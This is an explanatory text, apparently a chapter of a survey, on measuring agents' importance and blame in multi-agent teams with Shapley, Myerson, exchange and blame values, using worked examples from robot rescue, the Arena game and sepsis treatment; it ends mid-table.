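Some tasks, like football, need a full team, so smaller coalitions have no score. Stand-ins can fill the empty places in a simulator, but not in recordings of people. In *Select to Perfect*, Franzmeyer, Elkind and colleagues (2024) wanted to use recordings of human behaviour, such as driving, to train software that imitates only the people who improved the group's results. A recorded traffic scene might have a score based on the number of incidents, but no separate score for each driver.

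They proposed the exchange value, which is the expected change in the score when an agent takes the place of another agent chosen at random. If all groups have the same size, this works out as

exchange value of i = average score of groups with i − average score of groups without i.

Suppose the rescue team can send only two robots at a time. The scout and digger together rescue 18 people, the digger and carrier rescue 12, and the scout and carrier rescue none.

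| Robot | Average of the pairs with it | The pair without it | Exchange value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| Digger | 15 | 0 | 15 |
| Carrier | 6 | 18 | −12 |

If several sizes are possible, the exchange value is the average of these differences over the sizes. When every size is possible, Franzmeyer and colleagues show that it follows directly from the Shapley value:

exchange value of i = n/(n − 1) × (Shapley value of i − v(N)/n).

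For the rescue team, the Shapley values of 8, 17 and 5 become −3, 10.5 and −7.5. The ranking is the same, but zero now means an average member of the team instead of one that makes no difference. The scout's value is negative, even though it never lowers the number of people the team rescues, because a randomly chosen teammate would usually do more good in its place.

Exchange values always add up to zero, so unless all the agents are equal, some have negative values however good they are. An agent who never makes a difference gets −v(N)/(n − 1), which is −15 in a team of three that rescues 30 people. This makes the measure useful for choosing which agent to imitate or hire, but not for working out how much of the team's result is due to each agent.

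Metulini and Gnecco valued basketball players by the average win probability of their lineups. If data are available for every possible lineup, their method ranks players in the same order as the exchange value. With data on only some lineups, both can overrate a player who has good teammates. Franzmeyer and colleagues try to reduce the error from missing groups by sorting agents into clusters and estimating values for each cluster. In their tests, software that imitated only agents with high exchange values did better than software that imitated all agents.

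### A random policy as the baseline

Weinberg (2025), in *MACIE*, defines the various stand-ins for absent agents as cases of a "baseline policy", which could be random, idle or an earlier, less capable version of the agent. His tests use random actions, so an agent's value is the improvement over an agent that has learned nothing.

Weinberg fits a statistical model to recorded episodes and uses it to predict how events would have unfolded with a random agent, which avoids rerunning the simulator for each coalition. The calculations for 90 episodes took 3.18 seconds, compared with hours for Heuillet and colleagues. But the model explains only 62% to 78% of the variation in the data, and its errors carry over into the values.

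He tested the method in four environments. The agents followed greedy policies with preset skill levels rather than extensively trained ones. The last column below is the team's score minus the sum of the agents' values, which is the score the values imply for a team of random agents.

| Environment | Team's average score | Agents' values | Implied score of a random team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two agents crossing a grid | 7.69 | 4.87, 5.33 | −2.51 |
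| Three agents spreading out to cover landmarks | −73.44 | −6.60, −9.41, −10.46 | −46.96 |
| Two predators chasing prey | 0.00 | −8.33, 3.33 | 5.00 |
| Three traffic lights | −4.53 | −1.08, −0.54, −0.71 | −2.20 |

The grid result is the easiest to interpret. The more skilled agent has the higher value, and replacing either agent with a random one lowers the team's score substantially. Weinberg reports that the two values add up to 10.2, the difference between the trained team's score and the random team's.

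Taken at face value, the other three rows mean random agents would do better than the greedy ones. Weinberg accepts this for the traffic lights in one passage, but elsewhere he lists them among the tasks in which every agent helped. He also calls the landmark agents' values improvements, although they are negative in his table. The signs in those two environments are therefore uncertain.

Weinberg also calculates a "synergy index", which compares the team's score with the sum of the scores its members achieve alone. The index doesn't subtract the random team's score, so it can be positive even when there is no synergy. On the grid, the team scores 2.36 with only the first agent active, 2.82 with only the second, and 7.69 with both. Each agent adds the same amount whether or not the other is active, but the formula gives an index of (7.69 − 5.18) / 7.69, or about 0.33. Weinberg reports −0.10,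 which doesn't match the formula.

Weinberg did not need to sample in these tests. He drew 12 to 15 coalitions at random, but two agents can form only four coalitions and three can form only eight, so evaluating all of them would have taken less work and avoided sampling error.

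## Policies and attributes as players in one game, 2022

Running a team with stand-ins can show that one predator matters more than another, but not whether the difference comes from how it makes decisions or from its physical abilities. Heuillet and colleagues had to change the predators' speeds by hand to find out. Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez (2022), in *Towards a more efficient computation of individual attribute and policy contribution*, instead made policies and attributes players in the same game, so that one calculation scores them all. They imagine a football manager who uses a strong defender with poor shooting accuracy as the only forward. A single score for this footballer would be low, but it wouldn't show that the role didn't suit their skills.

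### Fifteen players and a rule for removing them

The test team has three agents: a warrior, a mage and a priest. Each has a policy and four attributes: maximum health, attack power, healing power and control chance (the chance of putting an enemy to sleep). That makes 15 players and 2¹⁵ = 32,768 coalitions.

The simulator needs three complete agents, so a replacement rule fills the gaps. An absent policy becomes one that does nothing, and an absent attribute becomes zero. If f is the simulator's score and ξᵢ is the stand-in for player i, the worth of a coalition K is

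v(K) = f(K, plus ξᵢ for every player i outside K).

Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez require stand-ins that make the score zero when all 15 players are absent. They note that idle policies and zero attributes won't give zero in every game, but they designed their score so that these stand-ins do in this one.

Under this rule, the effect of a player's absence depends on the kind of player. A warrior without a policy stands still, one without attack power does no damage when it hits enemies, and one without health is dead before the match begins.

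### The Arena game and its score

The simulation, Arena, imitates three-against-three matches in the online game World of Warcraft. Two teams take turns, and chance decides which team starts. The warrior hits one enemy and removes health equal to its attack power. The priest restores a teammate's health by an amount equal to its healing power. The mage tries to make one enemy miss its next turn, and succeeds with probability

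P = control chance × (1 + attack power / 20).

All agents start with the same attributes: health 100, attack power 10, healing power 5 and control chance 0.5. A warrior therefore removes 10 health points per round, a priest restores 5, and a mage succeeds 75% of the time. The match ends when every member of one team is dead, or as a draw after 1,000 rounds. The score is

S = 100 × (r/T + 1),

where T is the number of rounds, and r is 1 if the assessed team wins, −1 if it loses and 0 for a draw. The paper prints the two signs of r the other way round, but its own examples, in which a win in one round scores 200 and a loss in one round scores 0, fit only this version.

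Each team follows one of four policies:

- Idle: nobody acts.
- Random: each agent picks its target at random.
- Smart: the warrior and mage go for the enemy priest first, then the mage, then the warrior, while the priest heals its weakest living teammate.
- Learned: a neural network, trained by reinforcement learning against the other three policies in turn, controls all three agents. It won every match against them.

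This gives 16 pairings. Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez simulated every coalition 72 times in each, or about 2.4 million matches per pairing. Calculating the Shapley values for one pairing took between 4.5 and 17 hours.

### The Myerson value

To save time, they turned to a measure that an economist had devised for another purpose. In *Graphs and Cooperation in Games* (Myerson, 1977), Roger Myerson studied how the payoffs in a game might depend on who can cooperate with whom. The players are the nodes of a graph, and a link joins two players who can deal with each other directly. If a coalition's members are all connected, directly or through other members, it keeps its worth. If it falls into separate pieces, it gets only what the pieces are worth separately:

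v_G(S) = the sum of v(T) over all connected pieces T of S.

The Myerson value is the Shapley value of this restricted game.

Suppose the scout A and the digger B on the rescue team can each talk only to the carrier C, so the only links are A–C and C–B. Without the carrier, the scout can't tell the digger where to dig, so the worth of A and B together falls from 18 to 0 + 6 = 6. The other worths stay the same, because the full team is still connected through C.

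| Measure | A (scout) | B (digger) | C (carrier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value, everyone can talk | 8 | 17 | 5 |
| Myerson value, links A–C and C–B | 6 | 15 | 9 |

The dividends explain the change. A and B used to create 12 rescues as a pair and got 6 each. They now also need C, so the same 12 rescues are split equally among all three, giving each 4. The scout and the digger lose 2 each, and the carrier gains 4 for passing on messages.

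Adding up separate pieces makes sense only if v(∅) = 0, because the sum would otherwise include the offset once for each piece.

Myerson justified the formula with two axioms. *Component efficiency* requires the players in each connected piece of the whole graph to share exactly what that piece is worth. *Fairness* requires that adding or removing a link between two players change both their values by the same amount. *New allocation rule based on graph structures* (2025) states that the Myerson value is the only rule that meets both.

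For the rescue team, we can find the values from the axioms alone:

1. With no links, each player is a separate piece, so A, B and C get 0, 6 and 0.
2. With only C–B, the total for B and C rises from 6 to 12. They gain equally, so B gets 9 and C gets 3.
3. With only A–C, nobody gains, because A and C can't rescue anyone together.
4. With both links, suppose A–C adds x to the values in step 2 for A and C. Then A gets x and C gets 3 + x. Compared with step 3, where C got 0, the link C–B has added 3 + x to C, so it must add the same to B, which gets 9 + x. The three values add up to 12 + 3x = 30, so x = 6.

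This gives 6, 15 and 9 again. *Conference Structures and Fair Allocation Rules* (Myerson, 1980) uses similar reasoning in a more general proof, which covers meetings of three or more players and games without side payments. Suppose two fair rules differ on some structure but agree on all smaller ones. Fairness makes the difference between the rules the same for all players connected to one another, so one rule would give all of them more than the other does, which is impossible if both divide the same total.

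The 1980 paper also shows that the fair rule has "balanced contributions". A's value would fall from 6 to 0 if B withdrew from all its links, and B's would fall from 15 to 9 if A did the same. Each would lose 6, even though they have no direct link and the digger's value is much higher.

### When a graph should affect importance

It is reasonable to require that two people gain equally from a link when both must agree to cooperate, since either could refuse. Robots don't bargain over their radio links, so using the graph to measure their importance requires a different justification.

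The best reason for using the graph is that it describes what the team can actually do. If the scout's radio reaches only the carrier, a simulation of A and B without C will show 6 rescues anyway, so the ordinary Shapley values of the measured scores are already 6, 15 and 9. If the radio reaches everyone, using the graph lowers the scout's and the digger's values by 2 points each for a limitation they don't have.

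Another reason is that some coalitions can be run but make no sense. *GStarX* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) explains how a neural network judges the mood of a sentence containing "good-natured and not a bad way to spend an hour". The Shapley value for "good" includes its contribution to a coalition with "not", which makes "good" look less positive, although "not" applies to "bad" in the sentence. *GStarX* instead uses a value related to Myerson's, which counts the interaction between two words only when a chain of linked words connects them.

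A graph can also separate players that are otherwise identical. Ackölf and Sparks (2026), in *Organizational Learning in Materials Discovery Campaigns*, treated databases as players in a search that ranks families of materials by an electronic property. A coalition's worth was how well its ranking agreed with measurements early in the search. Two databases from one provider ordered the families identically, so their Shapley values were the same, about 0.05 each. When Ackölf and Sparks let databases combine only in certain groups, based mainly on which organisation had produced them, the two values became 0.063 and 0.028. The two databases still ordered the families identically, so the difference comes entirely from the groups.

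### The graph of attributes and policies

Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez also use a graph, but to identify which simulations are unnecessary. Its links are meant to leave the worth of every coalition unchanged.

They sort attributes by how they affect a match. A *necessary* attribute is one without which the agent might as well not be there, such as health. An *active* attribute matters only when the agent acts, like a footballer's shooting accuracy. A *passive* attribute matters when something happens to the agent, like a footballer's resistance to being pushed. The Arena agents have no passive attributes, so the graph needs only these links:

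- the three agents' health attributes are all linked to one another;
- each agent's health is linked to its policy;
- each policy is linked to the agent's attack power, healing power and control chance, which are also linked to one another.

If the warrior's health is missing from an otherwise full coalition, the warrior's other four players are disconnected from the rest. A simulation of those four alone sets everyone's health to zero, so their worth is zero. The coalition is therefore worth as much as the ten players of the mage and the priest, and the program can reuse the result for those ten.

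Counting what can vary gives the saving. Each agent can be in one of ten states:

- Without health, it is dead, and its other four players make no difference (1 state).
- With health but no policy, it is alive and idle, and its three active attributes make no difference (1 state).
- With health and a policy, any combination of the three active attributes is possible (2³ = 8 states).

Three agents therefore have 10³ = 1,000 combinations of states, which replace 32,768 coalitions. Calculating the Myerson values was 19 to 66 times faster than calculating the Shapley values, depending on the pairing. For Smart against Smart, the time fell from about nine and a half hours to nine minutes.

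The rules of Arena would allow an even greater reduction in the number of teams to evaluate. A warrior can't heal or control anyone, so it can only be dead, harmless or fighting. A priest also has three distinct states, and a mage has four because attack power improves its control. That leaves 3 × 4 × 3 = 36 different teams. But using this shortcut would mean assuming which attributes each role needs, which is part of what the analysis is supposed to find out.

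Even with the graph, the number of combinations grows exponentially. Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez later gave each agent a defence attribute, which raised the number of players to 18 and the number of coalitions to 262,144. This was too many for their Shapley calculation without the graph, but manageable with it. If defence is passive, it also matters for an idle agent, so each agent has 1 + 2 + 16 = 19 states and the team has 6,859. Six agents of the original kind would have a million combinations with the graph and about a billion without it.

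For larger games, they suggest sampling. *Monte Carlo Techniques for Approximating the Myerson Value* (2020) explains that the best exact method must visit every connected coalition, of which there may be exponentially many, and tests three ways of sampling them instead. Researchers have since applied graphs to teams of language models. *Agents that Matter* compares Myerson values with other measures, and *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the dependencies between agents' outputs to reduce the computation.

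### Whether the shortcut gives the right values

The Myerson and Shapley values should be identical in Arena apart from random variation. The graph only cuts off players that belong to a dead agent, or attributes of an idle agent, and the rules already make these useless.

Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez compared the two sets of 72 results for each of the 15 players in each of the 16 pairings, using a statistical test for differences between distributions. Only one of the 240 comparisons showed a difference at the 5% level, and the two averages never differed by more than about 0.1 points. This is strong evidence that the graph fits the simulator, but it doesn't show that Shapley values are a good measure of importance.

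Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez warn that the results will be wrong if the analyst places an attribute too high in the graph's hierarchy. For example, if the analyst assumed that attack power is necessary for the warrior, and so counted a warrior without it as dead, the values for the Smart team against an idle enemy would change as follows.

| Player | Correct graph | Attack power treated as necessary |
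|---|---|---|
| Warrior's health | 34.44 | 9.44 |
| Warrior's attack power | 1.11 | 9.44 |
| Warrior's policy | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| Mage's health | 33.33 | 41.67 |
| Priest's health | 33.33 | 41.67 |
| **Total** | **103.33** | **103.33** |

The total is still correct, so it gives no warning of the error.

Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez write that placing an attribute too low only slows the calculation, but this holds only if removing the attribute leaves the agent connected to its team. Their protocol links agents only through necessary attributes, and health is the only necessary attribute in Arena. If an analyst listed the priest's health as an active attribute, the priest would be cut off from the warrior and mage. The full team's worth against an idle enemy would then be 203.33, the sum of 100 for a draw by the priest and 103.33 for a win by the warrior and mage. This total is higher than the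 maximum possible score.

### Why health gets almost all the points

When Smart plays Smart, the team's average score is 99.87. The three health attributes get 28.53, 32.90 and 36.05, a total of 97.48, which leaves 2.39 points for three policies and nine other attributes. Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez conclude that staying alive matters most and call this a triviality. This finding comes more from the score and the stand-ins than from the agents.

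The table shows how the score depends on match length. An enemy warrior removes 10 health points per round, so it needs ten rounds to kill each idle agent.

| Result for the assessed team | Score |
|---|---|
| Dead at the start, loses in round 1 | 0 |
| One living idle agent, loses in round 10 | 90 |
| Two living idle agents, lose in round 20 | 95 |
| Three living idle agents, lose in round 30 | 96.67 |
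| Draw after 1,000 rounds | 100 |
| Win in round 30 | 103.33 |

A single agent that stands still until it dies earns 90 points. A second idle agent adds 5 points, and a third adds 1.67. Each agent's health is worth (90 + 5 + 1.67) / 3 = 32.22 points when averaged over the orders in which the agents can join. The paper reports the same value for an idle team against a random enemy.

Dividing r by T causes the steep rise at the start. The penalty for a loss in round 1 is ten times the penalty in round 10 and thirty times the penalty in round 30. The division also keeps the reward for winning small, because no win can come before round 30. The enemies have 300 health points between them, and only the warrior can reduce them, by 10 per round. A team that starts with full health therefore always scores between 96.67 and 103.33, whatever its policies, which is a range of 6.67 points on a scale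 from 0 to 200.

When the Smart team faces an idle enemy, any living member secures at least a draw, worth 100, and the three health attributes share this equally. Winning adds 3.33 and requires the warrior's health, policy and attack power, which get 1.11 each. If the score were 1 for a win and 0 for anything else, the same matches would give very different values.

| Player | Value under the paper's score | Share of total | Value if only wins count |
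|---|---|---|---|
| Warrior's health | 34.44 | 33.3% | 1/3 |
| Warrior's policy | 1.11 | 1.1% | 1/3 |
| Warrior's attack power | 1.11 | 1.1% | 1/3 |
| Mage's health | 33.33 | 32.3% | 0 |
| Priest's health | 33.33 | 32.3% | 0 |
| All others | 0 | 0% | 0 |

Both scores are zero for the empty coalition, so both meet the paper's requirement.

The score doesn't reliably show how often a team wins, either. The learned team won every match against the random team and scored 101.72, while the Smart team scored 102.83 against the same opponent. The Smart team can't have won more often, so it must have won faster. An average near 100, which the paper takes to mean that matches usually end in draws, could equally come from a team that wins half its matches and loses the other half.

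### Starting from a living team

An analyst could measure what the agents do for their team by comparing it with three living agents that stand idle. The idle agents score 96.67 against a Smart enemy, so the Smart team has only 99.87 − 96.67 = 3.20 points to share. The analyst can subtract 96.67 from every score to give the empty coalition its required value of zero. Health would then be a fixed condition of the game instead of a player, which leaves 12 players. The graph method would need only 9³ = 729 combinations, since no agent could start dead.

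Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez's results allow a similar comparison, although they didn't run this game. They calculated Shapley values for both a Smart team and an idle team against the same Smart enemy. Because the Shapley value is additive, subtracting the idle team's values from the Smart team's gives the Shapley values of a new game. In this game, a coalition's worth is its score when its policies act minus its score when the same agents stand idle.

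| All five players of | Smart team | Idle team | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrior | 29.51 | 28.06 | 1.45 |
| Mage | 33.73 | 33.06 | 0.67 |
| Priest | 36.61 | 35.56 | 1.05 |
| **Sum** | **99.85** | **96.68** | **3.17** |

(The sums differ slightly from the reported scores because of rounding.)

In the original values, the priest comes first and the warrior last. After the subtraction, the warrior comes first and the mage last, and the Myerson estimates give the same order. The priest's lead came mostly from the value of its health to a team that does nothing. Each total is a sum over an agent's players, which can favor an agent with more of them, but the mage comes last even though it has four useful players and the others have three.

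The paper's table shows the three agents of an idle team as equally important only against idle and random enemies, although the text says they are equally important whatever the enemy does. Against the Smart enemy, the health values of the warrior, mage and priest are 28.06, 33.06 and 35.56, and against the learned enemy they are 37.22, 29.72 and 29.72. In both cases, the agent that the enemy attacks first has the highest value. Under the published rules, the order of attack shouldn't matter, because an idle team has the same total health whoever dies first. The simulator may therefore differ from its description.

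### What the rankings within each agent show

Health aside, the values match the agents' roles. The warrior's attack power matters, but its healing power and control chance don't. The priest's healing power matters, but its attack power doesn't. The mage needs control chance and, to a lesser extent, attack power. The calculation used only the scores of simulated matches, which suggests the method could also identify useful attributes in a game whose rules are less obvious.

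For the mage, Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez say that it would be hard to predict which of the two attributes matters more, even for someone who knows the rules. The formula for P does settle the order. Without control chance, the mage never succeeds. Without attack power, it still succeeds half the time instead of three-quarters of the time. If the benefit to the team were proportional to P and depended only on the mage, two-thirds of it would need health, policy and control chance, and the other third would need attack power as well. Control chance would then get

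(2/3)/3 + (1/3)/4 ≈ 0.31

of the benefit, and attack power would get (1/3)/4 ≈ 0.08, a ratio of nearly 4 to 1. The ratio in the results is usually about 3 to 1.

We can't tell from the values whether an agent's policy matters more than its main attribute. A warrior's policy achieves nothing without attack power, and attack power achieves nothing without a policy, so the two are interchangeable players and should have equal values. The same is true of the priest's policy and healing power. In Smart against Smart, the priest's policy gets 0.28 and its healing power 0.33. This gap of 0.05 must be due to chance, so it gives an idea of how precise the estimates are. The mage's policy gets 0.34, only 0.06 more than the priest's, so we can't tell which of the two policies matters more. The warrior's policy, with 0.49, is more clearly ahead.

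Useless attributes provide another check on the precision. A warrior can't use its control chance, yet in Smart against Smart this attribute gets 0.04, which is significantly different from zero at the 1% level in the paper's test. With hundreds of tests, a few such results are likely by chance. Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez avoid this problem by counting a player as relevant only if it passes at the 0.1% level.

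The ranking also depends on the opponent. For the learned team, the three policies have these values:

| Opponent | Warrior's policy | Mage's policy | Priest's policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | 0.83 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | 0.75 | 0.53 | 0.29 |
| Smart | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Learned | 0.07 | 0.90 | 0.11 |

A mage that puts enemies to sleep is useless against enemies that never act. The priest does little against the Smart team, which, according to Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez, keeps putting the priest to sleep and kills it early. When two learned teams meet, each mage concentrates on the enemy warrior, so stopping the other side's attacks matters more than attacking.

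Some values are negative. Against the learned team, the Smart warrior's policy and attack power get −0.18 each, so on average the team scored slightly less when its warrior fought than when it stood idle. A high value also doesn't mean that more of the same attribute would help. Angelotti and Díaz-Rodríguez warn that changing a team's policies or attributes in line with the values may not improve the team.

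Against an idle enemy, the learned team's values fit a game in which four players are indispensable to the win: the warrior's health, policy and attack power, and the mage's health. The paper doesn't mention this. Winning adds 3.33 points, as with the Smart team, but the warrior's policy and attack power get only 0.83 each instead of 1.11, and the mage's health gets 34.17, which is 0.83 more than the priest's. The mage's policy is worth nothing in these matches, so the mage only has to be alive. One possible explanation is that the network controls all three agents together and had never started a match with a dead mage during training, so it no longer directed the warrior properly. If so, the 0.83 points for the mage's health measure how badly the network performs with an unfamiliar stand-in, in this case a dead mage.

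## Does the value measure importance or blame?

In Arena, and in most of the games before it, an absent agent stands still, acts at random or dies. The values therefore measure what the team gains from the way its agents behave. Someone investigating a poor result usually wants instead to compare what the agents did with what they could have done.

Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, built a game for that purpose. Let J be the team's expected return, which is its total reward with later rewards counting slightly less. A coalition's worth is the amount by which J would rise if its members switched to their best policies while everyone else carried on as before:

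v(S) = J(best policies for S, actual policies for the rest) − J(actual policies).

If S is empty, no agent switches, so v(∅) = 0 without any shift. The full team's worth is the gap between its actual return and the best possible return, which Triantafyllou and colleagues call the team's inefficiency. The Shapley value divides this gap among the agents as blame.

The game is monotone, because an agent that joins a coalition can always keep its old policy. Triantafyllou and colleagues also prove the converse, that any monotone game with v(∅) = 0 is the blame game of some team. So we can't tell from a table of worths whether its values measure importance or blame. The rescue team's table could equally describe three robots that rescue nobody but could rescue 30 people if they all improved. In that case, 8, 17 and 5 would be their shares of the blame.

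An agent can also have both high importance and high blame. Suppose the rescue team saves 30 people, but would save 40 if the scout searched more systematically, and no other change would help. The scout then has an importance of 8 and a blame of 10, while the carrier has an importance of 5 and a blame of 0.

### A better policy can earn more blame

Blame should give agents a reason to improve. Triantafyllou and colleagues therefore propose *performance monotonicity*. Under this condition, an agent that changes its policy must not receive more blame if the other policies stay fixed and the team's return does not fall.

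The Shapley value fails this test in a game where two agents each choose 0, 1 or 2 once and share the reward.

| | Agent 2 plays 0 | Agent 2 plays 1 | Agent 2 plays 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 2 |
| Agent 1 plays 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Agent 1 plays 2 | 2 | 0.9 | 2 |

At first both agents play 0 and get no reward. Either could raise the reward to 2 by playing 2 instead, and they can't do better together. So each agent alone is worth 2, as is the pair, and each agent gets a blame of 1.

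Now agent 1 switches to playing 1, which raises the reward to 0.9. Agent 1 could still add 1.1 by playing 2, but agent 2 can no longer change the reward. Agent 1 therefore gets all the remaining blame, so the switch raises its blame from 1 to 1.1 even though it also raised the reward.

Any formula that avoids this must give up one of Shapley's conditions. Before the switch, the agents are interchangeable, so symmetry and efficiency require a blame of 1 each. After it, agent 2 makes no difference, so the null-player axiom (which Triantafyllou and colleagues call invariance) requires a blame of 0 for agent 2, and efficiency leaves 1.1 for agent 1. Performance monotonicity forbids agent 1's rise from 1 to 1.1, so no method can satisfy all four conditions.

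The Shapley value is defensible here. Before the switch, either agent could have corrected the outcome, and afterwards only agent 1 could, so it makes sense for agent 1 to take all the blame for a smaller failure. But this is a poor incentive for an agent that has to choose between 0 and 1. If the agent can also play 2, the problem disappears in this example, because its blame is then zero.

The problem can remain even when an agent is able to choose its best policy. In one of the paper's experiments, agent 1 moves through a grid where some squares carry penalties, and agent 2 can override its moves at a penalty of 0.05. Agent 1 makes the optimal move 40% of the time and otherwise follows its own policy, which may be based on wrong penalties. Agent 2 plans its overrides using an estimate of that 40%. A correct estimate gives the team the best return it can get with this partner, but agent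 2 could have lowered its blame under the Shapley value by planning with a wrong estimate.

### How much blame to hand out

A simple method that does satisfy performance monotonicity sets each agent's blame to v({i}), the improvement it could have made alone. In the example, agent 1's blame falls from 2 to 1.1. But before the switch each agent's blame is 2, so the total is twice the inefficiency. The method also assigns no blame when the outcome could improve only if two agents changed together.

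Triantafyllou and colleagues tested how much blame each method assigns when improvement takes more coordination. Four agents, with weights of 1, 2, 3 and 4, move through a graph. At each step they earn 1 point if the combined weight of those choosing action 1 reaches a threshold, and lose 1 point otherwise. All four always choose action 0. A coalition can remove all of the inefficiency if its weight reaches the threshold, and none of it otherwise. These rules imply the following blame totals, as percentages of the inefficiency.

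| Threshold | Fewest agents who must change | Shapley | Banzhaf | Each agent alone | Average participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 50% | 400% | 100% |
| 7 | 2 | 100% | 125% | 0% | 33% |
| 9 | 3 | 100% | 75% | 0% | 13% |
| 10 | 4 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 7% |

At a threshold of 7, the Banzhaf value assigns too much total blame to the team. The heaviest agent is decisive in five of the eight coalitions it could join, the next heaviest in three, and the other two in one each, so their values sum to 10/8.

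The last column is Triantafyllou and colleagues' own method. It takes every non-empty coalition, splits its worth equally among its pivotal members (those who make a difference to at least one coalition), and averages over all 2ⁿ − 1 non-empty coalitions:

blame of a pivotal agent i = 1/(2ⁿ − 1) × the sum of v(S) / (number of pivotal agents in S) over all S that contain i.

In the two-agent game, agent 1's blame is (2 + 2/2)/3 = 1 before the switch and (1.1 + 1.1)/3 ≈ 0.73 after it, so this time the improvement lowers its blame. However, much of the inefficiency is not attributed to any agent. The total blame is the average worth of the non-empty coalitions, which is only a fifteenth of the inefficiency when all four agents have to change to reduce it.

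Average participation also guarantees performance monotonicity only if the same agents are pivotal before and after the change. In the example, agent 2 stops being pivotal, so whether monotonicity holds depends on the rewards. If the reward of 0.9 were 0.4 instead, agent 1's blame would rise from 1 to 1.07 even though agent 1 improved the team's reward from 0 to 0.4.

An investigator may also have to estimate the agents' policies. Triantafyllou and colleagues propose that uncertainty about the policies should never increase an agent's blame. They name this rule after the jurist William Blackstone, who thought it better that ten guilty people escape than that one innocent person suffer. In their tests, Shapley values based on a single estimate typically assigned an agent too much blame. Values calculated to obey the rule never did, but they assigned less blame as the uncertainty grew, and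 too little blame can encourage bad behaviour.

All these methods score agents only by results. An appendix to *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* describes a driver who ignores a stop sign but could not have prevented the resulting crash, and another who obeys the speed limit but would probably have avoided the crash by speeding. A method based on results assigns more blame to the law-abiding driver. Assigning blame according to duties requires information that the characteristic function doesn't contain.

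### Blame for one failure

A team's expected return is an average over runs, but people often want to know who caused one particular accident. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) makes this distinction and studies specific events within a run. The natural question is what would have happened in that run if an agent had acted differently and the same chance events had occurred. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) treats the actions in a run as players and simulates changes to them using chance events consistent with what happened.

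*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a clinician and an AI assistant treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the assistant at step 10, the treatment would have succeeded with probability 0.82. About 0.37 of this effect comes from how the clinician and the assistant would have acted afterwards, and about 0.45 from changes in the patient's condition. The method uses the Shapley value to divide only the 0.37 between the clinician and the assistant. Dividing all 0.82 between them would hide how much of the effect comes from changes in the patient's condition.

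This precision depends on assumptions that records of past treatment can't confirm, because two causal models can fit the same records but give different results for what would have happened in this patient's case.

When an agent built on a language model fails a task, a developer can rerun the task from a chosen step. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) warns that this also redraws every random choice that follows, so even an irrelevant early step seems to matter. It looks instead for the last step at which a new choice still measurably changes the chance of failure. When several steps share responsibility, it uses the Shapley value to divide that responsibility among them.

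### Help and duplication can look alike

If either of two faults would have been enough to cause a loss, the Shapley value gives each half the blame. *CausalLoss-Fin* (2026), which studies losses made by financial agents, presents this as better than forcing a choice between them. But two faults that cause a loss only in combination also get half each. An engineer needs to distinguish these cases, because repairing just one fault prevents the loss only when both were needed to cause it.

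The same ambiguity affects importance. In each of these three teams, both agents have a Shapley value of 5.

| | Either agent is enough | Both are needed | They work separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worth of agent 1 alone | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Worth of agent 2 alone | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Worth of both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Each agent's Shapley value** | **5** | **5** | **5** |
| **Interaction** | **−10** | **10** | **0** |

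The interaction in the last row is v(12) − v(1) − v(2) + v(∅). It is positive if the agents help each other and negative if they duplicate each other's work. In larger teams, it can depend on who else is present. The rescue team's scout and digger have an interaction of 12 without the carrier and 18 with it.

Contributions can also cancel out. Suppose one robot delivers 5 parcels alone, another delivers 15, and the two together deliver 10 because they get in each other's way. The weaker robot adds 5 when it joins the empty coalition and reduces the worth by 5 when it joins its partner, so its Shapley value, the average of the two, is 0. A player that never makes a difference also gets 0, but this robot changes the worth of every coalition it joins.

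Two papers raise a related objection to Shapley values for a model's inputs. They call an input relevant if it appears in at least one rule that guarantees the model's prediction and has no unnecessary conditions. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows that a relevant input can have a value of zero while an irrelevant one has a nonzero value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that irrelevant inputs can outrank relevant ones in yes-or-no functions with any number of variables. Shapley values therefore can't serve as a test of relevance in this sense. The results don't show that the values are wrong as averages, because a Shapley value measures an input's average effect rather than whether it appears in such a rule.

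In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020), Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues describe a model that multiplies independent inputs that each average zero. If any input is unknown, the expected output is zero, so all the inputs get equal values whatever their size. With inputs of 100 and 0.1, the output is 10 and each input gets 5. The equal split is reasonable if the question is which inputs the result needed, but it doesn't show which input was unusually large.

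The obvious remedy is to report interactions alongside the values. *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* covers both in one framework. However, the 15 players in Arena form 105 pairs and 455 groups of three, so the list of scores soon becomes inconveniently long.

### Teams that would never form

The Shapley value can also depend on coalitions that make no sense. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with three inputs, where the third is always the product of the first two. If a method treats the third input as unknown and fills it in independently, the model receives combinations that can't occur, such as 2, 3 and 50. The model wasn't trained on such combinations, so its outputs for them may not be sensible, but they still affect the scores. Kumar and colleagues also cite work showing that a developer can exploit this by building a model that discriminates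 on real cases but looks fair on the artificial ones.

For teams, the objection is weaker if an agent could actually be absent. Robots break down, so it is useful to know how a team performs without its carrier. The objection is stronger when a trained policy is used in a situation it has never seen, as may have happened when the learned Arena team had a dead mage.

One response is to leave out the unrealistic coalitions. Kumar and colleagues discuss a version of the Shapley value that averages over only some orders, such as those in which causes come before their effects. If the rescue team never goes out without its digger, we count only the two orders in which the digger comes first.

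| | Scout | Digger | Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
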